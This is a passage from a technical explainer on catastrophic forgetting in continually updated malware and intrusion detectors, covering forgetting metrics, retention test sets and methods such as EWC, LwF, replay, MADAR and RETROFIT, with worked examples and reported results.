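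A larger window slows poisoning and adaptation by almost the same factor, and it doesn't change the maximum shift an attacker can eventually achieve. The false alarm limit involves a similar compromise, because real drift also makes the detector reject more normal samples, so the limit may stop updates just when the detector has to adapt.

To distinguish ordinary drift from manipulation by an attacker, an operator needs evidence that the attacker doesn't control. A record of a planned software rollout could explain a sudden change in traffic, as could similar changes at independent sites. Some features are also harder to manipulate than others. Huang and colleagues note that the sender of an email controls its content but not the information that mail servers add on the way. An operator could let a detector adapt quickly to changes in features that are hard to manipulate, and require more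 evidence before it adapts to changes in the rest.

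## What does an updated detector forget, and how is the loss measured?

An update can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of accuracy on earlier data, even if every label is correct and no attacker has tampered with the data.

### How new training displaces old knowledge

A detector stores what it has learned in its weights, and a single weight usually helps it recognise several kinds of attack. Training adjusts the weights to lower the error on the current data. If those data contain no examples of an older attack, training can make that attack harder to detect without raising the error.

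A linear detector might add up the weights of the features an app has, subtract 2, and flag the app if the result is above zero. Sending text messages has a weight of 2.5, and loading code from an outside server has a weight of 0.5. An old malware family does both, so it scores 1 and the detector flags it. Then harmless apps begin to send text messages too. They score 0.5 and cause false alarms. Training on these new apps lowers the text-message weight to 1 but leaves the other weight at 0.5, because none of them load outside code. The harmless apps now score −1, but the old family scores −0.5, so the detector misses it.

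If the training data had still included the old family, the update could have raised the second weight to 2. The family would then have scored 1 and the harmless apps −1, so the detector could have classified both correctly. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) makes the same point about neural networks. A network that learns two tasks one after the other forgets the first, but it can learn both if their examples are mixed, so a lack of capacity doesn't cause the forgetting. The paper also recounts that experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed drastic forgetting after only a little training on new data, although in 1986 Hinton and colleagues had expected only mild forgetting because many small weight changes might cancel out.

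Network detectors also forget earlier data. In *NIDS Neural Networks Using Sliding Time Window Data Processing with Trainable Activations* (2024), a model trained on one traffic dataset adapted easily to a second, but its accuracy on the first fell as retraining continued.

Researchers still disagree about where in a network the loss occurs. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that it is concentrated in the deeper layers. It also cites an analysis suggesting that a little replay (mixing stored earlier samples into the new training data) protects the network's internal representation, but that the output layer needs more. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines whether forgetting is partly a side effect of poor representations rather than an unavoidable result of training on new data.

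### Deleting old samples has a similar effect

A detector retrained from scratch has no old weights to overwrite, but it can learn only from the samples still in the training data. If the operator keeps the latest three months of data and an attack last appeared a year ago, the new model will catch that attack only if it resembles something in those three months. This also applies to random forests and other models that operators usually rebuild at every update.

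The volume of new samples gives antivirus companies a reason to delete old ones. *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (Rahman, Wright and Coull, 2022) cites a count of more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, which would add up to a billion in about six years. A company can drop older samples and risk missing old malware that returns, retrain less often and let its detector become outdated as malware changes, or pay to retrain on everything.

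### Why old attacks still matter

Malware families come and go within months. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) reports 913 families in the EMBER files from January 2018. Only 551 of them appeared again in February, alongside 425 new ones. Some families persisted, such as Emotet, which was among the ten most common in 11 of the year's 12 months. Fareit was in the top ten in eight months and Zusy in seven. A detector trained only on the latest month would therefore have few or no examples of many families that might soon reappear.

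Attackers can also bring old malware back on purpose. In what Rahman and colleagues call a retrograde malware attack, the operator updates the detector with new samples only, the detector forgets an older family, and the attacker releases that family again, perhaps slightly modified. *MalCL* (2025) describes the same threat and argues that evasion becomes more likely as the time since the original training grows. Both describe a possible attack and give no count of real cases. But the attack takes little effort, since anyone who can get a copy of the detector can test old files on each new version.

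Antivirus products also use signatures, patterns that identify known files. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that signatures reliably catch malware seen before but miss slightly modified versions. Forgetting is therefore most dangerous when it affects altered versions of old malware, because only the learned detector can catch them.

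### Three settings

How much a model forgets depends on what it has to learn. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three settings in *Three types of incremental learning*. In the table, x is a sample, y is its label, and c is the context the sample comes from, such as a time period or a group of classes.

| Setting | What changes | What the model must do | Example in security |
|---|---|---|---|
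| Domain-incremental | The data change, but the classes stay the same | Predict y from x | Is this file benign or malicious? |
| Class-incremental | New classes appear over time | Predict both c and y from x | Which of all known families is this? |
| Task-incremental | New tasks appear, and the model is told which one applies | Predict y from x and c | Which family of ransomware is this, given that it is ransomware? |

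A benign-or-malicious detector fits the first setting, because it always chooses between the same two classes. Family classification fits the second. The third requires reliable outside information about each sample, such as an analyst's report that a file is ransomware. With that information, an operator could train a separate model for each task and avoid forgetting altogether.

In a comparison of eleven methods against forgetting, Rahman, Wright and Coull measured on EMBER how much the loss depends on the setting. With none of these methods, a benign-or-malicious detector that trained only on each new month averaged 93.1% accuracy, compared with 95.9% when it retrained on all the data so far. The corresponding figures for family classification were 26.6% and 87.7%, or 75.7% and 97.1% when the classifier was told which task each sample belonged to. A family classifier that sees only new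 families during an update can lower its error by never predicting the old ones, whereas a benign-or-malicious detector gets fresh examples of both classes every month.

The family result probably overstates forgetting in practice, because each family appeared in only one training batch. In the real stream, more than half of January's families returned in February. The small gap for the benign-or-malicious detector could still hide the complete loss of a rare family, because it is averaged over all files.

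### A matrix of past performance

To measure forgetting, the operator needs a separate test set for each period or attack. Let R(i, j) be the detector's performance on test set j after update i. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed filling in this whole matrix. In the example below, each update adds training data for one new attack, and the entries are detection rates in percent:

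| After update | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | – | – |
| 2 | 80 | 94 | – |
| 3 | 60 | 85 | 93 |

Each column shows how detection of one attack changed as the detector was updated. The empty cells, if filled in, would show how well the detector recognised an attack before training on it. The final average is (60 + 85 + 93)/3 = 79.3%, but it doesn't show whether the detector forgot attack A or never learned it.

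Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define forgetting as the drop from the best earlier result to the current one. After update k, average forgetting is

F = 1/(k−1) · Σ [max R(i, j) − R(k, j)], summed over j = 1 to k−1,

where the maximum covers all updates i before k. Attack A has lost 95 − 60 = 35 points and attack B 94 − 85 = 9, so average forgetting is 22 points. Attack C doesn't count yet, because no update has followed the one that introduced it.

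Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced, compares the current result with the one immediately after the model learned the attack:

BWT = 1/(k−1) · Σ [R(k, j) − R(j, j)], summed over j = 1 to k−1.

Backward transfer here is (−35 − 9)/2 = −22, the same size as forgetting but with the opposite sign. The two measures differ when an update improves an old result before later updates worsen it. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task whose accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8, while backward transfer is −0.2, measured from the initial 0.7.

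A detector that is never updated forgets nothing, so a low forgetting score doesn't show that a detector is good unless it also learns new tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore measure intransigence, which is how much worse the updated model does on the newest task than a model trained on all the data together. If a model trained on all the data would catch 96% of attack C, the detector in the example has an intransigence of 3 points.

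For family classifiers, a drop may also come from confusion between similar classes. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that the forgetting measure wrongly counts this confusion as forgetting. Telling 100 families apart is harder than telling 10 apart, even for a model that has forgotten nothing. Ghiani and colleagues' results suggest the size of this effect. Their classifier added ten Android families at a time until it had 100, and its average forgetting was 2.65% even when it trained on all earlier data at every step. It is therefore more informative to compare a method's forgetting with that of such a model than with zero.

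### What the averages hide

Suppose attack A makes up 1% of 100,000 attacks. If its detection rate falls from 95% to 60%, the detector misses 400 of the 1,000 cases instead of 50, but the overall detection rate falls by only 0.35 percentage points. If the same update raises the detection rate for all other attacks by 0.4 points, the overall rate rises slightly. In a stream where 10% of samples are attacks, the loss on attack A lowers accuracy by 0.035 points.

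Averaging over attack types, as in the matrix, gives attack A as much weight as any other. This can exaggerate the importance of an attack that will never return. But attack A's 1% share describes past traffic, and an attacker who discovers the gap can make the attack far more common. An operator should look at each attack's detection rate before relying on either average.

Even the rate for a single attack can hide a loss, because gains on some samples cancel losses on others. Suppose the old and new detectors both catch 900 of 1,000 old malicious apps, but the new one misses 40 that the old one caught and catches 40 that it missed. Forgetting is zero, yet 40 threats can get through again. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such newly wrong predictions negative flips. The negative flip rate is the number of samples that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong,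 divided by the number of all samples, so here it is 4%. The positive flip rate counts the opposite changes. If the previous model was the best so far,

forgetting = negative flip rate − positive flip rate.

Ghiani and colleagues measured these flips in Android detectors that they updated every three months. On apps from 2017 to 2019, a neural network fine-tuned only on new data had an average negative flip rate of 3.17% for malware from past and current periods. The rate was still 1.16% when the network was fine-tuned on all the data so far. Linear detectors fine-tuned only on new data had rates of about 6%. These figures slightly understate the problem because the denominator is all malware, including apps that the old detector had already missed.

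The flip rate for benign apps was only 0.48%, but the data contained nine benign apps for every malicious one, so an update created about four new false alarms for every three newly missed malicious apps. Ghiani and colleagues assumed that all labels were correct, and wrong labels could cause more flips.

### Forgetting in networks of connected devices

In March 2026, Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, published a detailed test of forgetting in network intrusion detection. They simulated networks of small connected devices that pass messages along to a central node, and four attacks on how these devices choose their routes:

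- In a blackhole attack, a device attracts traffic and then discards it.
- In a flooding attack, a device sends requests that force its neighbours to keep answering.
- In a worst-parent attack, a device misleads its neighbours into using bad routes.
- In a local-repair attack, a device keeps triggering unnecessary repairs of the network.

Each of the four attacks came in three versions, which started suddenly, switched on and off, or changed gradually in intensity. Each version ran in networks of 5, 10, 15 and 20 devices, which gave 48 domains. The detector was a neural network for sequences. Every minute it received the mean and standard deviation, across all devices, of seven measurements, such as the number of control messages sent. It trained on one domain after another and always had to distinguish normal traffic from an attack, so this was the domain-incremental setting.

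Banerjee and colleagues tried four orders of arrival. They ranked the domains by how well a detector trained on each one worked on the others, then presented them from best to worst, from worst to best, alternating between the two extremes, or at random. They compared plain fine-tuning with five methods:

- Replay mixes stored samples from earlier domains into the new data.
- Generative replay uses artificial samples from a second model instead.
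- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier domains.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the new model to stay close to the old model's outputs.

Their stability score averages backward transfer over every step of training. In the matrix above, backward transfer is −15 after the second update and −22 after the third, so stability would be −18.5. The score therefore can't be compared directly with results from studies that report only the final value. Plasticity is how much training on a new domain improves performance on it, on average. Training efficiency is the fastest method's training time divided by the given method's, so a method that scores 0.5 takes twice as long to train as the fastest. The ranges in the table cover the four orders, and F1 is averaged over the four attack types.

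| Method | F1 | Stability | Plasticity | Training efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.54 | −0.38 to −0.31 | 0.13 to 0.40 | 0.85 to 0.96 |
| Replay | 0.78 | −0.11 | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| EWC | 0.61 | −0.28 to −0.15 | 0.08 to 0.19 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| SI | 0.59 | −0.09 to −0.06 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| LwF | 0.50 | −0.26 to −0.10 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
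| Generative replay | 0.52 | −0.35 to −0.28 | 0.13 to 0.38 | 0.40 to 0.51 |

Plain fine-tuning forgot the most. After training on all 48 domains, it separated blackhole attacks from normal traffic no better than chance. Replay had by far the best F1, and its stability was the same in every domain order. Compared with the fastest method, replay took roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as long to train, and EWC took about five times as long.

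SI forgot the least, mainly because it learned so little. Plasticity can also be low because a detector already recognised a new domain before training on it, but SI's F1 scores make that unlikely. On local-repair attacks it scored only 0.58, compared with 0.63 for plain fine-tuning. Banerjee and colleagues recommend SI for devices with little storage, though they acknowledge that it adapts slowly to new attacks. Even that recommendation is doubtful, because SI's gain in F1 over fine-tuning is small.

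The order of arrival changed some of the rankings. EWC forgot less than LwF in random order (−0.15 against −0.22) but more in worst-to-best order (−0.17 against −0.10). A study that tests only one order can make a method look better than its rivals only because of that order.

The simulations lacked the noise of real networks, and the researchers did not measure memory or energy use on actual devices. Many domains differed only in network size or in the timing of the same attack, so a later domain could refresh what the detector had learned from an earlier one. A stream of less similar attacks might cause more forgetting.

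### A test set of earlier attacks

An operator can check for forgetting with a retention test set, a fixed collection of earlier attacks and benign samples that never enters the training data. Rahman and colleagues' *MADAR* experiments used this approach with a separate test set for each period, such as nine yearly sets for Android apps from 2008 to 2016. In live use, the procedure could be:

1. Before each update, set aside some labelled samples from every period and known family.
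2. After the update, run the old and new detectors on the whole collection.
3. Compare the detection rate for each family and the false positive rate for each period, and list all negative flips.
4. Investigate any family whose detection rate has fallen by more than a set limit.

The labels are already known and have had time to settle, so the operator gets the result as soon as training ends.

The benign samples help show whether a detector that misses an old family after an update needs retraining or only a lower threshold. Suppose the family's scores fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, so the detector now misses the whole family. If nearly all benign samples score below 0.2, lowering the threshold to 0.3 would restore detection without retraining. If many benign samples also score around 0.45, the detector can no longer tell the two apart and has to relearn the family.

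A small test set can miss a small loss in detection. Suppose an updated detector no longer catches one variant that makes up 5% of a family. A random sample of 20 files from that family has a 36% chance of containing none of the variant, compared with 0.6% for a sample of 100. This is a realistic case, because Rahman and colleagues found in *MADAR* that large EMBER families split into several groups with different features. Another 11,433 malicious files had no family label, and many appeared to come from unknown families. A test set built from named families would leave these files out, so it also needs a random sample of malware without family labels.

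A retention set is also a poor guide to how the detector handles modified attacks. It contains the original files, which signatures may catch anyway, but an attacker is likely to reuse an altered version. Analysts could add altered copies that still work, but they would have to guess which changes an attacker might make. Near-duplicates can hide forgetting, because a detector trained on a close copy of a test file may recognise that file after forgetting the rest of its family. The operator should therefore put close copies either all in training or all in the test set.

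The results also become less reliable as the same test set is reused. An operator who tries 20 versions of an update and keeps the one with the best retention score will partly select for luck on those files. Regularly replacing some of the samples reduces this effect, but then a change in the score may come from the new samples. The old and updated detectors therefore have to run on the same version of the set.

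An update that lowers the score may still be acceptable, since some old attacks no longer work on current systems. A detector that learned nothing from the new data would keep all its old results, so a perfect score doesn't justify an update.

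## Which methods limit forgetting, and at what cost?

A detector that retrains on all its past data forgets little, but each update takes longer than the one before. Other methods save time and storage by carrying over something smaller, such as a measure of how much each weight matters, a copy of the old model, a selection of old samples, or a second model that generates artificial ones. Rules on keeping and sharing malware samples and proprietary programs can also prevent an operator from storing old data at all, as He, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *RETROFIT*.

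### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains the detector on new data only, but penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the old data. It minimizes

L = L(new) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², summed over all weights i,

where L(new) is the classification loss on the new data, θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, estimates its importance. For each old sample, EWC measures how steeply the log-probability of the label changes with the weight, then squares these slopes and averages them. A weight that barely affected the old predictions has an Fᵢ near zero and can change freely.

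With a suitable strength, the penalty can prevent the forgetting seen in the previous section's linear detector. Training on harmless apps that sent text messages lowered the detector's text-message weight from 2.5 to 1, and it then missed an old malware family that also loaded outside code. Suppose the loss on the new apps is (w − 1)², where w is this weight, and λF = k. The total loss is lowest at w = (2 + 2.5k)/(2 + k). With k = 2, w is 1.75, so the old family scores 0.25, the harmless apps score −0.25, and the detector classifies both correctly. With k = 0.5 it still misses the family, and with k = 8 it still flags the harmless apps.

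Even at the best setting, the two scores are only 0.5 apart. Training on the old family as well would have raised the weight for loading outside code and put the scores 2 points apart. EWC doesn't raise that weight, because none of the new apps load outside code. It can slow the loss of old knowledge, but it can't make improvements that require training on the old data.

Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses a similar penalty but estimates each weight's importance during training, by adding up how much changes to that weight reduced the loss. Banerjee and colleagues attribute EWC's long training times to its repeated Fisher calculations, which SI avoids. An operator using EWC has to calculate the importances before deleting old data. The original EWC adds a new penalty term after every update, while an online version keeps a single running total.

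### Copying the old model's outputs

Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses a technique called distillation. It runs the old model on the new samples, then trains the new model to fit both the true labels and the old outputs:

L = L(new) + λ · Σ D(f(x), f_old(x)), summed over the new samples x,

where D measures the difference between the two outputs. The operator needs to keep only the old model, and only until the update ends. But the old model's outputs on new samples reveal little about features that no longer occur in them. If no new app loads outside code, LwF can't teach the new model how the old one used that feature.

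Distillation can also pass on the old model's errors. Suppose the old model gives a new malicious app a score of 0.1, while the app's true label is 1. If D and the classification loss are both squared differences, the score that minimises the total loss for this app is (1 + 0.1λ)/(1 + λ). This is 0.55 when λ = 1 and 0.4 when λ = 2, so with a threshold of 0.5 and λ = 2, the new model misses the app, as the old model did. On unlabelled samples, only the distillation term remains, so the update becomes a form of self-training.

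Ghiani and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to samples that the old model classified correctly. Their extra loss is

Σ [α + β · c(x)] · ½‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²,

where c(x) is 1 if the old model was right about x and 0 if it was wrong. They used α = 1 and β = 0.5, so correct outputs had a weight of 1.5 and wrong ones still had a weight of 1. On Android apps from 2017 to 2019, adding this loss to plain fine-tuning cut the share of malware that the detector newly missed after an update from 3.17% to 1.05%, and F1 rose from 84.5% to 86.5%. On apps from 2014 to 2018, the share fell from 2.92% to 1.75%, but recall also fell, from 84.9% to 81.3%. One likely reason is that the new model still had to imitate the old one's misses. Setting α to zero would remove that pressure, but lower values of α also let more new errors through.

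### Replaying old samples

Experience replay stores labelled samples in a memory buffer and mixes some of them into each training batch. The operator can keep the buffer a fair random sample of the whole stream without knowing the stream's length. A buffer with room for M samples stores the first M. After that, the n-th sample in the stream replaces a random stored one with probability M/n. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes a variant, Dark Experience Replay, that combines replay with distillation.

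Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) uses the buffer to check the direction of each training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new samples and r the gradient on a random batch from the buffer. If g · r is zero or more, a small step that lowers the new loss doesn't raise the old one, and training proceeds as usual. If g · r is negative, A-GEM replaces g with

g′ = g − (g · r)/(r · r) · r.

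For g = (1, −2) and r = (1, 1), g · r is −1 and g′ is (1.5, −1.5). Since g′ · r = 0, a small step using g′ leaves the average loss on the stored batch roughly unchanged. The detector can still get worse on one old family if it gets better on another, because the two changes can cancel out in the average.

iCaRL (incremental classifier and representation learning) is a method for classifiers that have to learn new classes, such as malware families. It divides a fixed buffer equally among the known classes and keeps the samples, or exemplars, whose internal representations lie closest to the average of their class. The classifier then trains on the new classes and the exemplars, with distillation to preserve its outputs for the old classes. A buffer of 2,000 samples has room for 40 per family when there are 50 families, but only 20 once there are 100.

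Generated replay uses a second model, trained on earlier data, to produce artificial old samples. The old detector labels them, and the new detector minimizes

L = s · L(new) + (1 − s) · L(generated),

where s is the weight of the new data. The generator has to learn from its own output as well as the new samples, so its mistakes can build up over many updates, as can the old detector's labelling errors. Security data are also hard to imitate. The features of a program constrain one another, so a generated vector may describe a file that couldn't run. Banerjee and colleagues blame the poor results of generated replay in their tests on a failure to reproduce how network traffic develops over time.

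Some methods instead add new parts to the network and leave the old ones unchanged. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* notes that such methods are hard to use when every prediction has a strict time limit. *Adapter-Based Few-Shot Continual Learning for Malicious Packet Recognition* (2026) uses small added modules, called adapters, to learn new kinds of malicious packets from a few examples without storing old ones.

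The table shows the estimated extra storage, at four bytes per number, for a neural network that Rahman, Wright and Coull used on EMBER files. The network has about 3.1 million weights, and each file has 2,381 features.

| Method | What the operator keeps | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| EWC (online version) or SI | Old weights and the importance of each | 25 MB |
| LwF | Old model, until the update ends | 13 MB |
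| Generated replay | Old model and a generator twice its size | 38 MB |
| Experience replay or A-GEM | Labelled samples | 10 MB per 1,000 samples |
| iCaRL | Labelled samples, and the old model until the update ends | 10 MB per 1,000 samples, plus 13 MB |
| Retraining on everything | All labelled EMBER files from 2018 | 7 GB |

For this detector, a thousand old samples take up less space than a second copy of the model, so most machines have room for a small buffer. An operator who might change the features later would also have to keep the original files, which take up far more space.

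### Eleven methods on malware data

Most of these methods come from computer vision, where researchers often test them on handwritten digits. In 2022, Rahman, Wright and Coull tried eleven of them on malware. In the monthly test, a detector learned to separate benign from malicious EMBER files, one month of 2018 at a time. In the family tests, a classifier learned new malware families at each step. With EMBER, it started with 50 families and learned five more at a time, up to 100. With Drebin, which contains Android malware, it started with 10 and learned two more at a time, up to 18. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over all steps.

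| Method | Monthly detection, EMBER | New families, EMBER | New families, Drebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 93.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 |
| EWC | 92.8 | 8.4 | 46.3 |
| EWC, online version | 93.1 | 9.0 | 47.1 |
| SI | 93.0 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| LwF | 93.2 | 11.9 | 27.8 |
| Generated replay | 93.2 | 26.9 | 55.1 |
| Generated replay with distillation | 93.2 | 27.0 | 55.1 |
| Replay through feedback (generator inside the detector) | 93.1 | 26.6 | 55.0 |
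| Brain-inspired replay (generates internal representations) | 93.4 | 26.7 | 58.7 |
| Experience replay | 75.9 | 28.0 | 55.2 |
| A-GEM | 77.5 | 28.0 | 47.8 |
| iCaRL | – | 62.8 | 96.2 |
| All data so far | 95.9 | 87.7 | 99.0 |

In monthly detection, the best method, brain-inspired replay, gained only 0.3 of a possible 2.8 percentage points. On new EMBER families, only iCaRL clearly beat training on the new data alone. It was still 25 points below training on all the data, compared with less than 3 points below on Drebin. Rahman, Wright and Coull suggest that iCaRL's fixed buffer holds too few samples of each family when it has to cover EMBER's 100 families instead of Drebin's 18.

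Several methods did much better when the classifier was given the group of families each sample belonged to. Experience replay then reached 94.0% on EMBER and 99.6% on Drebin, close to the 97.1% and 99.7% from training on all the data. LwF reached 93.9% and 94.9%. The group is rarely known in a live system, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform in ordinary detection.

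Rahman, Wright and Coull suspect that the methods failed because malware data are more complex than images of digits. Malware families overlap in the EMBER features, while the digits form fairly clear clusters. The digit studies also create drift artificially, by rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way, whereas the EMBER files changed naturally.

In a second experiment, they simply kept all the old files and added a random share of them to each month's new data:

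| Share of old data replayed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93.0% |
| 1% | 93.9% |
| 5% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 95.4% |
| 100% | 96.4% |

Replaying 1% of the old data worked better than any of the eleven methods. In December, this meant training on about 6,500 old files alongside 100,000 new ones. Replaying 20% closed 59% of the gap to full retraining with about half the training effort, and replaying 50% closed 71% of it with 35% less effort than full retraining. The remaining gap still matters, since the detector's average error rate was 5.0% with 20% replay, nearly 40% higher than the 3.6% with all the data.

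This success makes the 75.9% for experience replay in the monthly test puzzling, because that method also replays old samples. A later comparison in *MADAR* also found a gap between replay methods. Experience replay fell from 80.6% with 1,000 samples in memory to 70.0% with 400,000, while random replay rose from 93.6% to 96.0%. Experience replay's low scores are therefore probably due to how its code used the old samples, and are not good evidence against replay in general.

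### Choosing samples by family

Random replay contains few examples of rare families and may leave some out entirely. Rahman and colleagues designed MADAR (malware analysis with diversity-aware replay) to cover more of the variety among and within families. Before each update, it selects old samples as follows:

1. Divide the replay budget between benign and malicious samples. The split was equal for EMBER and 90% benign for Android apps, in line with the data.
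2. Divide the malware budget among the families. Ratio budgeting gives each family a share in proportion to its size, and uniform budgeting gives all families the same number.
3. If a family has no more samples than its budget, take all of them.
4. Otherwise, take half of the family's budget from its typical samples and half from its unusual ones.
5. Add randomly chosen benign samples, and train on the selection together with the new data.

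MADAR finds the unusual samples with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random points. A sample that differs from the rest ends up alone after only a few splits. MADAR treats about 10% of each family as unusual. One version applies this test to the raw features, and another to a 128-number representation inside the detector, which takes less computation.

Suppose the malware budget is 900 samples and three families have 8,000, 900 and 100 samples. Ratio budgeting selects 800, 90 and 10. Uniform budgeting allows up to 300 per family, so it selects 300, 300 and 100.

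The table shows the percent accuracy of classifiers that learned new families, up to 100 in each dataset. MADAR used uniform budgeting on the raw features.

| Replay budget | EMBER: iCaRL / random / MADAR | Android: iCaRL / random / MADAR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.9 / 51.9 / 66.4 | 43.6 / 43.8 / 57.3 |
| 1,000 | 60.0 / 75.4 / 79.4 | 61.7 / 70.2 / 76.2 |
| 10,000 | 64.6 / 83.5 / 84.8 | 81.5 / 86.4 / 89.8 |
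| 20,000 | 66.8 / 84.6 / 85.8 | 84.6 / 89.1 / 91.5 |
| All data | 86.5 | 94.2 |

MADAR's advantage was greatest with the smallest budgets. With 100 samples for up to 100 families, uniform budgeting can keep about one sample from each family, while a random draw takes several from the large families and none from many small ones. At 20,000 samples, about 6% of the EMBER dataset, MADAR was within a point of training on everything, but random replay was only 1.2 points behind MADAR. Rahman and colleagues emphasize MADAR's 19-point lead over iCaRL, the best earlier method. Most of that lead comes from replaying enough real samples, since random replay with 1,000 samples beat iCaRL with 20,000.

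In monthly detection, the choice of which samples to replay hardly mattered. On EMBER, MADAR with ratio budgeting reached an average accuracy of 93.7% with 1,000 replayed samples and 96.0% with 200,000, while random replay reached 93.6% and 95.9%. Training only on new data gave 93.1%, and training on all the data gave 96.4%. On Android apps, MADAR led random replay by half a point with 1,000 samples and trailed it by 0.1 points with 100,000. A detector that flagged nothing would score about 89% on the Android data. Average accuracy also can't show whether MADAR protects rare families.

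Ratio budgeting suits monthly detection better because EMBER contains about 2,900 malware families. Equal shares would give much of the budget to tiny families, and a budget of 1,000 would be too small to include one malicious sample from each family.

MADAR depends on family labels, which often arrive late or not at all. It puts all malicious EMBER files without a family name into a single group, so its family budgets can't balance the different kinds of malware within that group. This matters little for family classifiers, which need family labels for training anyway. For a detector that only separates benign from malicious files, random replay is simpler and nearly as accurate.

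MADAR also keeps every earlier sample and selects from them again before each update, so the budget reduces training time but not storage. An operator with a fixed buffer would have to choose samples as they arrive, before knowing which families will become common.

### Bringing old attacks back after a drop in accuracy

Replay can also be delayed until a detector begins to fail. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (Knapińska and Furdek, 2026) tested this on three attacks against optical fibre networks. An attacker can jam a signal with light on the same frequency, weaken it with a strong signal on a nearby frequency, or squeeze the fibre to scramble the light's polarization. Each attack had a mild and a strong version. The detector, a small neural network, classified measurements that network equipment already records every minute,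 such as received power and error rates.

The detector updates itself after every 100 samples:

1. Classify the samples, wait for their true labels and calculate the accuracy.
2. If the accuracy is at least 90%, train on the samples as they are.
3. If it is lower, replace random benign samples with stored attack samples until attacks make up half of the batch, then train.

A batch with 13 attacks would gain 37 old ones and lose 37 benign samples. The size of the batch and the model stay the same. If the operator can tell which old attack the new samples resemble, for instance by comparing them with stored samples, the replacements can come from that attack.

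Knapińska and Furdek ran the six attacks in 100 random orders, each order twice in a row, so that every attack returned. With replay, the detector recovered from a change of attack 13.5 batches sooner on average than without it. That is 1,350 samples, or almost a day at one sample a minute. Replay raised average balanced accuracy by only about 1%, but accuracy depended much less on the order of the attacks.

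In the detailed results, the 37% cut in adaptation time is for replay combined with a second hidden layer, although the abstract attributes it to replay. Replay alone reached its median accuracy 6% sooner than the deeper network alone, but took 13 batches longer to reach a balanced accuracy of 0.95.

The gains may also be smaller in practice. Each attack had only 1,440 recorded samples, fewer than the experiment needed to fill its 200 batches, so the stream must have repeated some of them. The returning attacks therefore looked exactly like the stored ones, but a real attacker might change the signal. The trigger must use balanced accuracy, as the experiments did, because ordinary accuracy could stay above 90% even if the detector missed every attack.

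This method repairs forgetting rather than preventing it, so it helps only against attacks that last longer than the labels take to arrive.

### Updating without old samples

He and colleagues designed RETROFIT for operators who can't keep old data. It combines the old model with a newly trained one, and follows the old model only where that model is reliable:

1. Freeze the old weights W and train a small correction A · B on the new data. A is a thin random matrix that stays fixed, so training changes only B. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, B might have 800 numbers instead of the layer's 100,000 weights.
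2. Learn a mask M that decides how much of each number in B to keep. On each labelled sample, the merged model imitates the old model if that model is confident in the true class. If it isn't, the merged model imitates the newly trained one, provided that this one is confident in the true class.
3. Add the masked correction to the old weights, so the model doesn't grow.

If the labels are correct, the second step stops the merged model from copying the old model's confident errors on labelled samples, which it might do with LwF.

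He et al. trained a neural network on Android apps from 2014 and updated it once for each of the next four years. The table shows F1 after the last update.

| Method | Apps from 2014–2017 | Apps from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.759 | 0.425 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.656 | 0.942 |
| LwF | 0.656 | 0.919 |
| Added modules (ResAdapt) | 0.746 | 0.945 |
| RETROFIT | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| All data so far | 0.943 | 0.938 |

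RETROFIT recovered most of the accuracy that fine-tuning had lost on old apps, and it learned new apps as well as fine-tuning did. LwF forgot as much as fine-tuning. The new apps in the test came from the same year as the training data, so the results don't show how well the detector would handle the following year's apps. The comparison also included no replay methods, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an operator loses by deleting old samples.

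Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FreeMOCA*, use a simpler method. They fine-tune the detector on new data and then blend the old and new weights in each layer:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ(old) + λ · θ(new).

A layer that changed more during training gets a smaller λ, so it keeps more of its old weights. In the text-message example, blending with λ = 0.6 gives a weight of 0.4 · 2.5 + 0.6 · 1 = 1.6. The old family then scores 0.1 and the harmless apps −0.4, so the detector classifies both correctly. With λ = 0.7 it would miss the family again. Blending works only if a model with weights between the old and new ones also performs well, which is more likely when training starts from the old weights and the data have not changed too much.

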